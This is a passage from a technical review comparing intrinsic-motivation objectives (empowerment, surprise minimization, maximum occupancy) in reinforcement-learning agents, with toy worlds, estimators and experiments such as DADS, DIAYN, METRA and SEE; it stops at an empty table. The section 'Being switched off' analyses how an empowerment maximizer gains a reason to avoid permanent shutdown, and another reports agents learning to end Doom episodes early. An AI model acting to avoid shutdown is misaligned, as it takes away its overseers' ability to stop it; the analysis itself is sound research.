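The empowerment agent started with 30 units of energy in the centre of a room. At each step it computed the five-step empowerment of every state it could move to next and moved to the one with the highest value, breaking ties at random. It preferred places such as the middle of the room, headed for food when its energy ran low, and alternated between the two "ad nauseam".

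The same thing happened in a physical simulation of a cart that slides along a track with a pole hinged on top. The upright position is unstable, so small pushes lead to very different results, and empowerment is highest there. The empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side through most of the permitted range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. The only randomness in the empowerment agent's behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment, so a more accurate estimate made its behaviour even less varied.

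*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) reports a similar comparison with hidden information. The grid had only 25 cells, with food sources in two opposite corners. At every step, each source had a 20% chance of switching between full and empty. An agent could see whether a source held food only while standing at it, and otherwise had to track the probability that it did. The agent could store up to 30 units of energy, and each meal provided 15.

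The occupancy agent reached both food sources in 94% of episodes, travelled between them 13.3 times per 1,000 steps, and spent 26% of its time on a source. Maps of the empowerment agent's movements over 100 episodes show that it went to one source and explored only the area around it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this partly to greater control near food. The outcome in their calculation includes the agent's energy, so near a source the agent can influence its future energy as well as its position. The pushable box on the endless grid raised empowerment for a similar reason.

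The short horizon probably contributed too. The two sources are eight moves apart, and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, whereas the occupancy agent's discount of 0.99 gave it an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't run a ten-step version because it would have required checking 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, action sequences for every combination of position, energy and belief, instead of 3,125. An agent with a longer horizon might well have used both sources. But the short horizon can't fully explain why the agent stayed put, because the potential policy of Ji and colleagues also went to one cell, with an effective horizon of 20 steps on a grid of the same size.

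The study also shows that local variety can be a poor indicator of coverage. A third agent followed active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach preferred states and to resolve uncertainty about hidden ones. At one setting, its choices were about as random as the occupancy agent's and it lived about as long, but it made only 3.8 trips between the sources per 1,000 steps and spent 41% of its time on food.

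### Kiefer's objections

Kiefer gave two reasons for setting the earlier experiments aside. First, the agents could observe the full state of the environment, which left active inference with no uncertainty to resolve. Second, β was zero by default, so the occupancy agent maximized only the entropy of its actions, not the full quantity the principle describes.

The 2026 study answers the first objection, at least for a small grid, since its agents couldn't see the food from a distance. The second has little force against the 2024 comparison with empowerment. Those environments were deterministic, so the transition entropy was zero and β could have no effect, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out. (They did use a positive β elsewhere, including in a test with a noisy room.)

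β would have mattered in the 2026 study because the food came and went at random, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote again set it to zero. Away from the sources, the agent's energy and beliefs change completely predictably, so the transition entropy is zero. The entropy is 0.72 bits at a source the agent checked one step ago and close to 1 bit at one it hasn't checked for a long time. The study's equations therefore suggest that a positive β would draw the agent towards food, and slightly more strongly towards the source it had left unchecked for longer. That could produce more trips or longer stays, so the occupancy agent's figures might be different with a positive β.

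Neither objection changes what the empowerment agent did, since β doesn't appear in its objective. A bigger concern is that Moreno-Bote is an author of both studies and of the principle that does better in them. But Ji and colleagues, who were studying a different question, also found that an agent trained on potential empowerment goes to the best available place.

"Coverage-seeking" is therefore a poor description of such an agent. It travels to fetch a key or food, and otherwise moves only as far as the next better position. On an endless empty grid, all cells score the same, so the agent will wander if the programmer breaks ties at random and never leave its first cell if the tie-breaking rule favours staying. The description fits skill-learning agents better, since their different skills have to end in different places, but even they have no incentive to visit everything they can reach.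 An action that succeeds too rarely can drop out of the best distribution, as the unreliable third action did in the examples of Nakagawa and colleagues, and the agent then won't deliberately visit the place that action leads to.

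## What the predictability term penalizes: noise that remains once the action is known

The second term of empowerment, H(S′|A), is an average surprise, like the quantity a SMiRL agent tries to lower. This similarity doesn't mean that empowerment has a SMiRL-style surprise minimizer built into it. The two averages are defined for observers who know different things, and in several simple worlds they favour different behaviour.

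### Two kinds of surprise

Residual entropy is the average surprise of an observer who knows the agent's starting state, its action and how the environment works. The reward that Berseth and colleagues use depends on the surprise of an observer who knows only a tally of the states the agent has visited during the episode, not its action or which state it has just left.

A night guard walks a fixed round of eight rooms. Each room comes up one time in eight, so someone who knows only these frequencies is surprised by 3 bits at every step. Someone who knows the guard's position and next move can predict the next room with certainty, so their surprise is zero.

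An agent that surprises only the better-informed observer is harder to find, because extra knowledge can't raise average surprise. For the moves an agent actually makes, residual entropy never exceeds the tally-keeper's average surprise. But empowerment's residual entropy is calculated over actions the agent could take. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor can also stay where it is without slipping. If it never moves, the tally-keeper is never surprised. The action distribution that maximizes empowerment in that cell still gives about two-thirds of the probability to the four slippery moves, so the residual entropy is 0.69 bits.

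Once an agent's behaviour has settled into a steady pattern, the tally-keeper's surprise splits into four parts:

average surprise = misfit + I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S) + H(S′|S,A)

The misfit is the extra surprise from a tally that doesn't match the true frequencies. I(S;S′), the link between the present state and the next, accounts for all 3 of the guard's bits. I(A;S′|S) is the control the agent actually exercises. For an agent that picks evenly among five connected rooms, this control is 2.32 bits and the other parts are zero. The last part is the noise that remains once the action is known.

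An agent that minimizes surprise gains equally from removing a bit of outcome entropy whether that bit comes from noise or from its own choice of actions, so it will give up using its control as readily as it shuts out noise.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine that separates noise from control. It has a display and an alarm, which will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing one of two digits in one of two colours. The agent picks the digit with a button, and a coin flip picks the colour. If the agent uses both digits equally, the display has 2 bits of outcome entropy, of which the colour is 1 bit of residual entropy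 and the digit is 1 bit of control.

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent always chooses play mode if its reward is its surprise at each observation, given its action. An agent rewarded for empowerment also chooses play mode. The surprise seeker gets a steady reward from the colour, and the empowerment maximizer gets its reward from the digit. Neither agent finds out at startup whether the alarm will ring, so leaving noise out of the score doesn't by itself make an agent choose to learn.

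Some of the surprise that remains once the action is known may come from the agent's ignorance instead of noise. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) separates the two. It takes the agent's expected surprise at the next state, given its action and experience so far, and subtracts the surprise that would remain if the agent knew the rules of its environment. The difference is what the agent can still learn. The agent seeks this difference and has a separate penalty for noise.

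An agent that calculates empowerment from its own forecasts can mistake a device it doesn't understand for one it can't control. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It forecasts a 50% chance of light for either button, so the outcome entropy and the outcome entropy given the action are both 1 bit, and the calculated empowerment is zero. After one press, it knows which is which, and the calculated empowerment rises to 1 bit.

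### Can observations be varied and unsurprising?

Kiefer sees a "prima facie conflict" between active inference and maximizing the variety of observations, because active inference requires observations to be unsurprising. Kiefer answers that the agent measures surprise against a model P, which describes the observations it expects and prefers and stays fixed while it plans. The agent then maximizes the entropy of Q, the distribution of its predicted observations, within the limits that P sets.

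The two quantities are linked by an identity:

average surprise under P = H(Q) + D(Q‖P),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Active inference calls this divergence "risk". Since risk equals average surprise minus H(Q), an agent can reduce it both by lowering its surprise and by raising the entropy of its observations. Risk is zero when Q matches P.

Suppose a flat has four rooms. If P gives each room 25%, every room has a surprise of 2 bits, and the agent can spread its time evenly without adding to its surprise. If P gives the kitchen 97% and each other room 1%, spreading its time evenly raises average surprise to 4.99 bits, compared with 0.04 bits for staying in the kitchen. The agent minimizes risk by following P exactly, which gives its observations an entropy of only 0.24 bits. Kiefer's answer is therefore sound, but how much the agent can vary its observations depends entirely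 on P.

The answer doesn't apply to SMiRL, which keeps refitting its model to the states the agent visits. As the fit improves, D shrinks towards zero and average surprise approaches the entropy of those states. The agent then can't move average surprise and entropy in opposite directions. Kiefer acknowledges that learning P's parameters is a further question.

Empowerment also avoids the conflict, but without needing a model of preferences. Its outcome entropy measures the variety of outcomes the agent could bring about, rather than the tally-keeper's surprise at what the agent does.

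### Four small worlds

The objectives are easiest to compare in worlds small enough to calculate.

- **Drifting room.** There are eight cells, and every step puts the agent in one of them at random, whatever it does.
- **Switched off.** The agent remains in one state forever.
- **Upright pendulum.** The agent gives the pendulum one small push and reads its angle half a second later from a noisy sensor.
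- **Quiet corridor.** There are nine cells in a row, with a door at one end that opens onto a wide floor. The agent can step either way or stay, and nothing else moves. In the table, the first three figures are for one step from the middle cell.

The pendulum is a metre long and is a simplified version of one in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024). Gravity adds to the effect of a push near the top and works against it near the bottom. After half a second, a small push has moved an upright pendulum 2.29 times as far as a hanging one. If the signal and the noise both follow normal distributions, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance). If the agent's pushes vary the reading of a hanging pendulum as much as the sensor noise does, empowerment is 0.5 bits when the pendulum is hanging and 1.32 bits when it is upright.

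The last two columns of the table show the highest and lowest entropy of visited states that the agent can achieve in each world. A state-entropy maximizer aims for the higher figure and a surprise minimizer for the lower one. All figures are in bits.

| World | Outcome entropy | Residual entropy | Empowerment | Highest entropy of visits | Lowest entropy of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
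| Switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright pendulum | 3.37 | 2.05 | 1.32 | higher if it swings | 2.05 if held still |
| Quiet corridor | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 3.17 inside, more beyond the door | 0 |

(The pendulum's entropies measure the angle in units of the sensor noise. With other units they would change, but empowerment would not.)

An agent that maximizes state entropy does almost as well in the drifting room as by pacing the corridor, though it would gain more by leaving through the door. Viteri and colleagues construct a three-state example in which every optimal policy for this objective moves to a state selected at random and stays there.

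A surprise minimizer does worst in the drifting room, and does equally well switched off or standing still in the corridor. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the same outcome in a static maze with one exit, where any policy of staying put satisfies the objective.

Empowerment is zero in the drifting room and when the agent is switched off, but positive in the corridor. Whether the agent leaves the corridor depends on its horizon. With a one-step horizon, the middle cell and its neighbours have equal scores. With a five-step horizon, the agent can reach 10 cells from the middle and 13 from the next cell towards the door, so it heads for the door.

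The pendulum's empowerment also depends on where the noise enters. Sensor noise is the same in both positions, so the larger effect of a push at the top increases empowerment there. If the pendulum also receives random outside pushes that are as strong on average as the agent's own, gravity amplifies both at the top. Empowerment then falls to 0.44 bits upright and 0.29 bits hanging, and the advantage of the upright position shrinks from 0.82 bits to 0.15.

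### Being switched off

Both terms of empowerment are zero in a permanent absorbing state, such as being switched off for good. An empowerment maximizer therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off whenever it could have some control elsewhere. A state-entropy maximizer would avoid it too, but for a pure surprise minimizer, no other state would be better.

A robot that maximizes empowerment has a reason to stay near its off switch, though not to press it. Suppose the robot can reach five cells in one step on an open grid, and in one particular cell it can also press a button that turns it off permanently. Being off is one more distinguishable outcome, so empowerment in that cell is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits instead of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

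Berseth and colleagues encountered a related problem. In the Doom games, their agents learned to end an episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents could finish quickly by stacking all the pieces in one tower. The reward in Tetris is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive, and a shorter game also accumulates less negative reward. The researchers made a failed game restart within the same episode, so that the agent had to learn to clear rows. Simulated humanoids trained with fixed episode lengths still learned to fall less often from a cliff and a pedestal, but had difficulty on a treadmill.

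Kiefer objects to the maximum occupancy principle's treatment of death as a frozen state. In a physically realistic model, an organism that dies loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, which results in a state of higher entropy. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an agent that seeks entropy, unless something in the model already preserves the distinction between agent and environment.

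In the table, this kind of death would look more like the drifting room than the switched-off state. A state-entropy maximizer that avoided a frozen death would favor a disordered one, and a surprise minimizer would do the opposite. Empowerment is zero in both cases because the agent's actions no longer make a difference, which is an advantage of leaving residual entropy out of the score. But this assumes that someone has already decided what counts as the agent and its actions, and Kiefer's argument is partly about that assumption.

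Mylonas and Moreno-Bote reply that survival is implicit in the occupancy principle, because programmers can model death as a state with only one action. That explains how their agents stay alive, but not why real death should be such a state. They could make a stronger reply: when β, the weight on residual entropy, is zero, as in most of the experiments, the agent values only the entropy of its own choices, so the disorder of a decaying body adds nothing.

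### A room full of noise

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested what happens when an objective rewards residual entropy. They made one room of their four-room world noisy, so that any action there randomly moved the agent to a neighbouring cell or left it in place.

In the middle of the noisy room, residual entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits and one-step empowerment is zero. An occupancy agent can choose evenly among nine actions in any of the rooms, so at β = 0.3 the noise adds 0.95 bits per step to its usual reward. The disadvantage comes later, because the agent can't reliably reach food if it can't control where it moves.

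Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased and less as the discount factor γ increased. The room attracted or repelled agents with a positive β, depending on γ. Far-sighted agents gave more weight to the danger of running out of energy.

An empowerment maximizer should avoid the room for a simpler reason. Its score there is close to zero, except where a random step might carry it through a doorway early enough for its later actions to matter. Its objective doesn't reward noise, so it doesn't need a longer horizon to offset such a reward.

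A second experiment used the cart with a pole hinged on top. On the right half of the track, the agent's chosen force failed with probability η, so the cart received no force. With β = 1, the agent spent the most time on that side at an intermediate value of η, whereas with β = 0 it spent less time there as η increased.

Residual entropy explains much of this pattern. It is zero when forces always work or always fail, and for any nonzero force it peaks when the force works half the time. Empowerment, by contrast, only falls as η rises. If the agent can tell the effects of its five possible forces apart, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits at η = 0, 1 bit at η = ½ and zero at η = 1.

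### Balancing

The two objectives look most alike in tasks where something can fall over. Tiomkin and colleagues started a pendulum hanging straight down and limited the agent's torque to 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of what it takes to hold the pendulum out horizontally. The agent knew the equations of motion. At each moment it calculated empowerment over the next half second and chose the torque that would lead to the highest value. It swung the pendulum back and forth, got it to the top after about 13 seconds, and kept it there with very small torques. The same method balanced a pole on a cart, and also a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

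Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, obtained similar behaviour from agents that learned the effects of their actions from experience. One agent swung up and balanced a pendulum that it saw only as 64 × 64-pixel images. Another kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, which fell under a random policy. On the cart with a pole, agents trained with empowerment reached about the same final performance as agents trained with either of two rewards for keeping the pole upright. They also learned about as fast as agents trained with the more informative of the two rewards, which penalized the squared angle from vertical.

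Zhao and colleagues also added empowerment to a reward for reaching a goal. The agent could take a short, narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wider one. As the weight on empowerment increased, the agent more often chose the wider tunnel, where it was less likely to bump into the walls and lose control of its movement.

Berseth and colleagues' humanoids learned to balance by minimizing surprise. They braced at the edge of a cliff, jumped forward to stay on a treadmill carrying them backwards, and kept their footing on a pedestal while random forces and flying boxes hit them. In Tetris, on a small board with three-square pieces, the agent played almost perfectly after 3,000 rounds of training and no longer lost games. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

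The table gives estimated entropies of the states that different agents visited. Some are negative because the models use continuous variables, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Game | Surprise minimizer | Untrained agent | Novelty seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −13.2 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −23.4 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
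| Berzerk (Atari) | 177.1 | 180.0 | 197.2 |

In the first three games, disorder grows unless the agent prevents it. An untrained agent already sees about as much variety as a novelty seeker, and a surprise minimizer has to learn skills to reduce that variety. In Berzerk, the surprise minimizer barely improves on an untrained agent. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, in general, minimizing surprise works best in high-entropy environments and maximizing it works best in low-entropy ones.

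Empowerment and surprise minimization both lead to balancing because a fall scores badly under either objective. Once a pole has tipped too far, a weak motor can do little about where it goes next, so empowerment drops. A fall also takes the agent into positions it has rarely seen, so surprise rises. The entropy in the empowerment score measures how many ways the pole could go if the agent pushed it, so it doesn't disturb the balance. The agent keeps those options open by hardly pushing at all, and the states it actually visits are repetitive, which keeps surprise low.

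Other objectives lead to the same behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave one agent a point for every step before the pole fell, and it kept the pole near vertical because that was the safest position. An active inference agent, which minimized surprise relative to a fixed set of desired states, also avoided large angles. Balancing is therefore weak evidence that two agents have the same objective.

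A pendulum that starts at the bottom would be a better test. An empowerment maximizer has reason to swing it up, because control is greater at the top. A surprise minimizer can get the same low surprise from a pendulum that hangs still as from one balanced upright, and hanging is steadier if outside forces jostle it, so the minimizer should leave the pendulum hanging. Berseth and colleagues' balancing tasks don't test this, because their humanoids start in positions they can fall from.

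## Estimating the two terms in learning agents

Most of the figures so far come from worlds small enough to list the probability of every outcome after every action, so a program can compute both entropies exactly. A robot with a camera would need the probability of each possible image after each action sequence, which it doesn't have. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* points out that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works by enumeration, and that the computation it requires grows exponentially. Outcome entropy is usually the harder term to learn, because p(s′) averages over everything the agent might have done.

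Learning agents therefore use approximations, and most of them replace action sequences with skills. The agent draws a code z from a distribution p(z), follows the policy that z selects, and arrives at an outcome S′. With Z in place of A, the mutual information has two equivalent forms:

I(Z;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S′).

The form on the left needs a model that predicts outcomes from skills, and the form on the right needs one that infers the skill from the outcome. The two forms are equal under the true probabilities, but learned models introduce different errors into each.

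### Predicting outcomes from skills

The forward route is the one that actually estimates variety and predictability. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, named "diversity" and "predictability" as the two aims of their method, DADS. It trains a model q(s′|s,z) to predict the next state from the present state and the skill. The reward for a step is

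r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)],

where the zᵢ are L other skills drawn at random (500 of them when the codes are continuous). The reward is high when the model expected this result from this skill and wouldn't have expected it from the others.

A wrong model raises average surprise, as it did for the gambler with the fair coin, so it makes both entropies look too large. Using q in place of the true probabilities overestimates residual entropy, which is subtracted, so the error is safe in that it makes control look too small. A wrong model of p(s′|s) overestimates outcome entropy, which is added, and this makes control look too large. Sharma and colleagues concede in an appendix that the inequality "goes the wrong way" for any approximation of this term. DADS therefore bounds the residual term but only approximates the outcome term, so its total can be too high or too low.

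Suppose one skill walks left down a corridor and another walks right. Three steps to the left of the start, only the left-walking skill can have brought the agent there, so its position already identifies the skill. The next step adds no information about the skill, so the mutual information for that step is zero. DADS compares the step with what both skills would do from that position and gives a reward of 1 bit. This may be closer to what the agent could do from there, but it depends on the model's prediction for a skill that has never been there. The two values agree if the agent draws a new skill at every step. When Sharma and colleagues tried this, learning slowed badly and the agent found no useful skills.

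DADS also gives the model's predictions a fixed width, so the agent gets almost no reward for two skills whose predicted results differ by much less than this width. The method nevertheless worked well for its time. A simulated humanoid learned several ways of moving without any task reward, and a planner then sequenced them to follow a series of goals with no further training.

### Guessing the skill from the outcome

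The reverse route trains a decoder, q(z|s′), which looks at the outcome and gives a probability for each skill that might have produced it. The true probabilities p(z|s′) are unknown, but the average of their logarithm splits into two parts:

−H(Z|S′) = E[log p(z|s′)] = E[log q(z|s′)] + E[log (p(z|s′)/q(z|s′))].

The last part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over outcomes, so it is never negative. Dropping it leaves the variational lower bound:

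I(Z;S′) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s′)] = E[log q(z|s′) − log p(z)].

The expression in the last brackets is the reward. The programmer knows H(Z) exactly because the agent draws the codes from a known distribution. The method therefore approximates only H(Z|S′), without estimating outcome entropy or residual entropy, and the error always makes control look smaller.

With eight equally likely skills, H(Z) is 3 bits. If each skill ends in its own room and the decoder has learned which room goes with which skill, the reward is 3 bits. The reward falls to 2 bits if the decoder gives the correct skill a probability of one half, to zero if it gives every skill one eighth, and to −3.64 bits if it gives the correct skill only 1%.

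*Variational Information Maximisation* used this bound in 2015 with a decoder for whole action sequences. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, applied it to skills that react to what the agent sees. In one test, the agent saw a pair of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one. The environment then drew random examples of the new digits from a collection of 60,000 handwritten images. The pair of images has an outcome entropy of about 32 bits, about 25 of which remain once the agent's actions are known, because the agent doesn't control the handwriting. A forward method would have to estimate both entropies and subtract one from the other. The decoder only had to infer what the agent had done, and the estimate came to 4.6 nats, equivalent to about 99.5 of the 100 digit pairs the agent could choose between.

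Belikov gives a more general reason why the reverse model is easier to learn. On a grid, only one action leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but the agent could move to any of four neighbours. If a forward model predicts the next position with a single bell curve, it will centre the curve between the four, where the agent never goes.

Reacting to events made a large difference in a noisy environment. In a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms with random pushes to the agent, skills with moves that depended on the agent's observed position gave an effective 45.9 outcomes, compared with 4.7 for skills with moves fixed in advance.

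Gregor and colleagues' method can also train the distribution p(z), which in principle performs the maximization in the definition of empowerment. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) found that an agent trained this way soon used only a handful of skills. It practised its most distinctive skills more often, so those improved while the others stagnated. Their method, DIAYN, fixes p(z) so that all skills are equally likely. It also applies the decoder to every state along the way and adds a small reward for random actions. To remain recognizable while acting randomly, a skill must stay in states far from those the other skills visit. DIAYN agents learned to run, hop and flip in simulated bodies without a task reward.

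The tightness of the bound depends on how accurate the decoder is, and the best decoder changes whenever the skills change. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) explain in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* that to compare two slightly different sets of skills, the agent has to run many skills from each set, fit a decoder to the results, and repeat this from many starting states. The leading method at the time did so for potentially thousands of candidate sets per update, which is practical only with a simulator. Levy and colleagues replaced most of those runs with a model that predicts a compressed summary of the outcome, and they learned skill sets about as large as the simulator-based method did.

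The guarantee can also fail. In a second algorithm by Gregor and colleagues, the agent's individual actions replace the code. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that randomness in the environment biases this algorithm's reward, so the algorithm settles on inferior solutions. The paper proposed correcting this by modeling the environment's dynamics, a step the reverse route had been designed to avoid.

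### Why new places earn so little

Neither entropy in the reverse form measures how many places the agent reaches. Gregor and colleagues noticed in 2016 that this discourages exploration. A state the agent has never seen might be the start of a new skill, but the decoder hasn't yet learned to associate it with any skill. In the example with eight skills, the agent gives up a reliable 3 bits in a familiar room for zero or less in the new one, so the next update trains it to avoid the new room.

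According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), the −log p(z) term should compensate for this because it gives a larger reward for rarely used skills, but it doesn't when neural networks estimate the reward. If p(z) is fixed and uniform, the term is the same for every skill, so it can't compensate.

Even with a perfect decoder, the agent gains nothing by going further once the decoder can tell all the skills apart. A set of eight skills that end on eight neighbouring floor tiles earns 3 bits, the same as a set of eight that end in different buildings. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) observed that skill-learning methods often stopped at simple skills because they had no incentive to find harder ones. They changed the reward to favour transitions that were hard to achieve with the current skills.

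Two other methods, APS (2021) and CIC (2022), went back to the forward form and estimated outcome entropy separately. Both measure how unusual a state is by its distance from its nearest neighbours among the states the agent has visited. A new state therefore earns a high reward before any decoder has learned about it. The separate estimate also counts noise. This noise cancels only if the estimate of residual entropy includes it too; otherwise, the agent earns some reward for watching a random screen.

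A separate estimate can also fail to guide the agent. Belikov describes a reward in which the H(S′) term has the same value for every state in a batch of training data, so only the predictability term can favour one action over another. The agent may then learn to visit just a few states that are easy to predict.

By 2024, one of the strongest skill-learning methods was METRA, whose designers had given up mutual information in favour of a measure based on distance. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argued that METRA was still close to mutual information. METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a point, and treats each code z as a direction on that map. An agent earns (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, which is how far a step takes it in its assigned direction. Zheng and colleagues showed that the way METRA learns the map is approximately a contrastive estimate of mutual information.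 This kind of estimate tests how well a step fits its own skill compared with randomly drawn ones:

I(Z;S,S′) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log of the average over z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)].

METRA's reward uses only the first term. The second is a penalty that depends on the length of the step on the map, regardless of which skill the agent is following. With two-dimensional codes, the full bound gives a perfectly aligned step a reward of 1.70 nats at length 5 and 2.06 at length 10. Without the penalty, the rewards are 5 and 10. METRA's reward therefore keeps growing with distance, while the full bound gives the agent little reason to go further once its skill is recognizable.

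Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, CSF. It matched METRA on most of six simulated tasks and did better than DIAYN, DADS and CIC in most settings. When they put the penalty back into the reward, CSF failed to discover skills. Their results support using mutual information to learn the map, but the reward that produced wide exploration was no longer a bound on mutual information.

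### States that vary continuously

Positions, angles and speeds raise a further difficulty because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Suppose a robot's eight actions lead to eight adjoining stretches of a 2-metre track, each 25 centimetres long, and the robot stops at a random point within the chosen stretch. In metres, the outcome entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the residual entropy is log₂ 0.25 = −2 bits. In centimetres, they are 7.64 and 4.64 bits. The difference is 3 bits in both units, the number needed to choose among eight actions. Uneven changes of scale, such as measuring distance logarithmically, also leave the difference unchanged, but they can change how behaviours rank by entropy alone.

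The standard case is the Gaussian channel. The outcome is the agent's action plus independent noise, S′ = A + W, where A and W follow normal distributions with variances P (the signal) and N (the noise). Variances of independent quantities add, and a normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v). The two terms are therefore

h(S′) = ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)) and h(S′|A) = ½ log₂(2πe·N),

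and their difference is

I(A;S′) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

No other action distribution with the same variance carries more information, so this is also the capacity. If a robot's choices spread its final position with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the capacity is 3.33 bits. With 1 centimetre of noise it is 6.64 bits, and with 1 millimetre it is 9.97. Each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 3.3 bits. With no noise the capacity is infinite, because the robot could encode any amount of information in the decimal places of its position.

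Capacity also grows without limit as P increases. *Variational Information Maximisation* notes that the variances can diverge in Gaussian models, and limits the entropy of the actions. Belikov suggests limiting the range of actions and adding noise to the decoder's input.

Even if capacity goes to infinity in every state as the noise shrinks, an agent can still choose between states if the differences between them stay finite. In the earlier pendulum example, a push had 2.29 times as much effect at the top as at the bottom, and with strong sensor noise, capacity was 0.82 bits higher at the top. As the noise approaches zero, both capacities go to infinity, but their difference approaches log₂ 2.29 ≈ 1.20 bits.

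*C-STEP* turns this observation into a definition for deterministic machines. Noise that is the same in every state doesn't change their ranking, so the definition leaves residual entropy out and keeps only the largest possible outcome entropy, which an agent attains by spreading its outcomes evenly over everything it can reach:

E(s) = log (volume of the set of states reachable from s).

This is the continuous version of counting reachable cells on a grid. The derivation assumes that the noisy outcome has the same entropy as the noiseless one, which is nearly true only if the reachable set is much wider than the noise in every direction. A strip 10 metres long and 1 millimetre wide has the same area as a square with 10-centimetre sides, so they rank equally under this definition. But with 1 centimetre of noise in each direction, the strip offers about 8 bits of control and the square about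 3.

In the *C-STEP* experiments, a program simulated 150 possible one-second flights of a drone from its current position and speed. It estimated the size of the region that the drone could reach without a collision, and multiplied the reward for approaching a target by log(c × size). This multiplier depends on the units of size, so the constant c sets how large the region has to be before the reward is positive. On 100 simulated courses, a drone trained with the ordinary reward succeeded 82% of the time. With c = 0.5, the most cautious setting, the drone succeeded 99% of the time and took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.56. *C-STEP* didn't compare this reward with other methods for safe navigation.

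### Learning both policies at once

The skill-learning methods above maximize effective empowerment, so they don't send the agent to places where it could exert more control. In October 2026, *Scaling Empowered Agents* presented SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), which does, and tested it in much larger worlds than earlier work on potential empowerment had used.

SEE trains two policies. In each episode, the potential policy first moves the agent for 100 steps. The agent then draws a random code and follows the skill policy for the rest of the episode. The skills are used to estimate how much control the agent has from where the potential policy left it, and this estimate becomes the potential policy's reward.

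The estimate works in three stages:

1. A classifier looks at the state where the skill began and a state some random number of steps later, and learns to tell the true code from randomly drawn ones. It uses the same map of directions as CSF.
2. The skill policy earns a reward when the classifier recognizes its code. A second network learns to predict the discounted total of these rewards from any state.
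3. SEE averages the predictions for eight random codes. With an accurate network and the full contrastive reward, this average is a lower bound on what the current skills achieve, which in turn is a lower bound on potential empowerment.

SEE has the same conflict over the penalty term as CSF, since it needs both wide exploration and a valid bound. It leaves the penalty out for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50%, and applies it in full for the final 20%. With the full penalty, the reward compares each code with 1,023 random ones, so it can't exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits however much control the agent has.

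The largest test was Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off monsters. The agent received no reward for any of the game's 22 achievements. SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration methods based on intrinsic rewards. The two scores don't reflect equal amounts of experience, because SEE's step count excludes the simulator steps used to train its classifier, about 0.9 for each counted step.

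The potential policy typically collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Different skills then made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, mined stone, built a furnace or killed an enemy. Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent trained only to stay alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

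Survival is the more informative of these results. The researchers defined the outcome as the agent's inventory, partly because an agent that seeks control over its own health might learn skills that damage it. An agent that seeks control over its inventory has an obvious reason to collect materials, since collecting them changes the inventory directly. Staying alive doesn't itself change the inventory, but the agent learned to do it because a dead player can't change its inventory at all.

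SEE also worked with continuous movement. A simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of an arena, and its skills then fanned out in all directions. When the outcome was the position of a ball, the robot went to the ball and its skills kicked it in different directions. A gripper moved behind some blocks, where its skills could knock them about. Two earlier methods for potential empowerment, the 2015 method and one by Zhao and colleagues, mostly failed at these tasks. However, the researchers had to rebuild both because complete code wasn't available. Zhao and colleagues' method learns a compressed model in the form of a Gaussian channel and calculates the capacity with a formula. Robots trained with it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where they could do the least with it.

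The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
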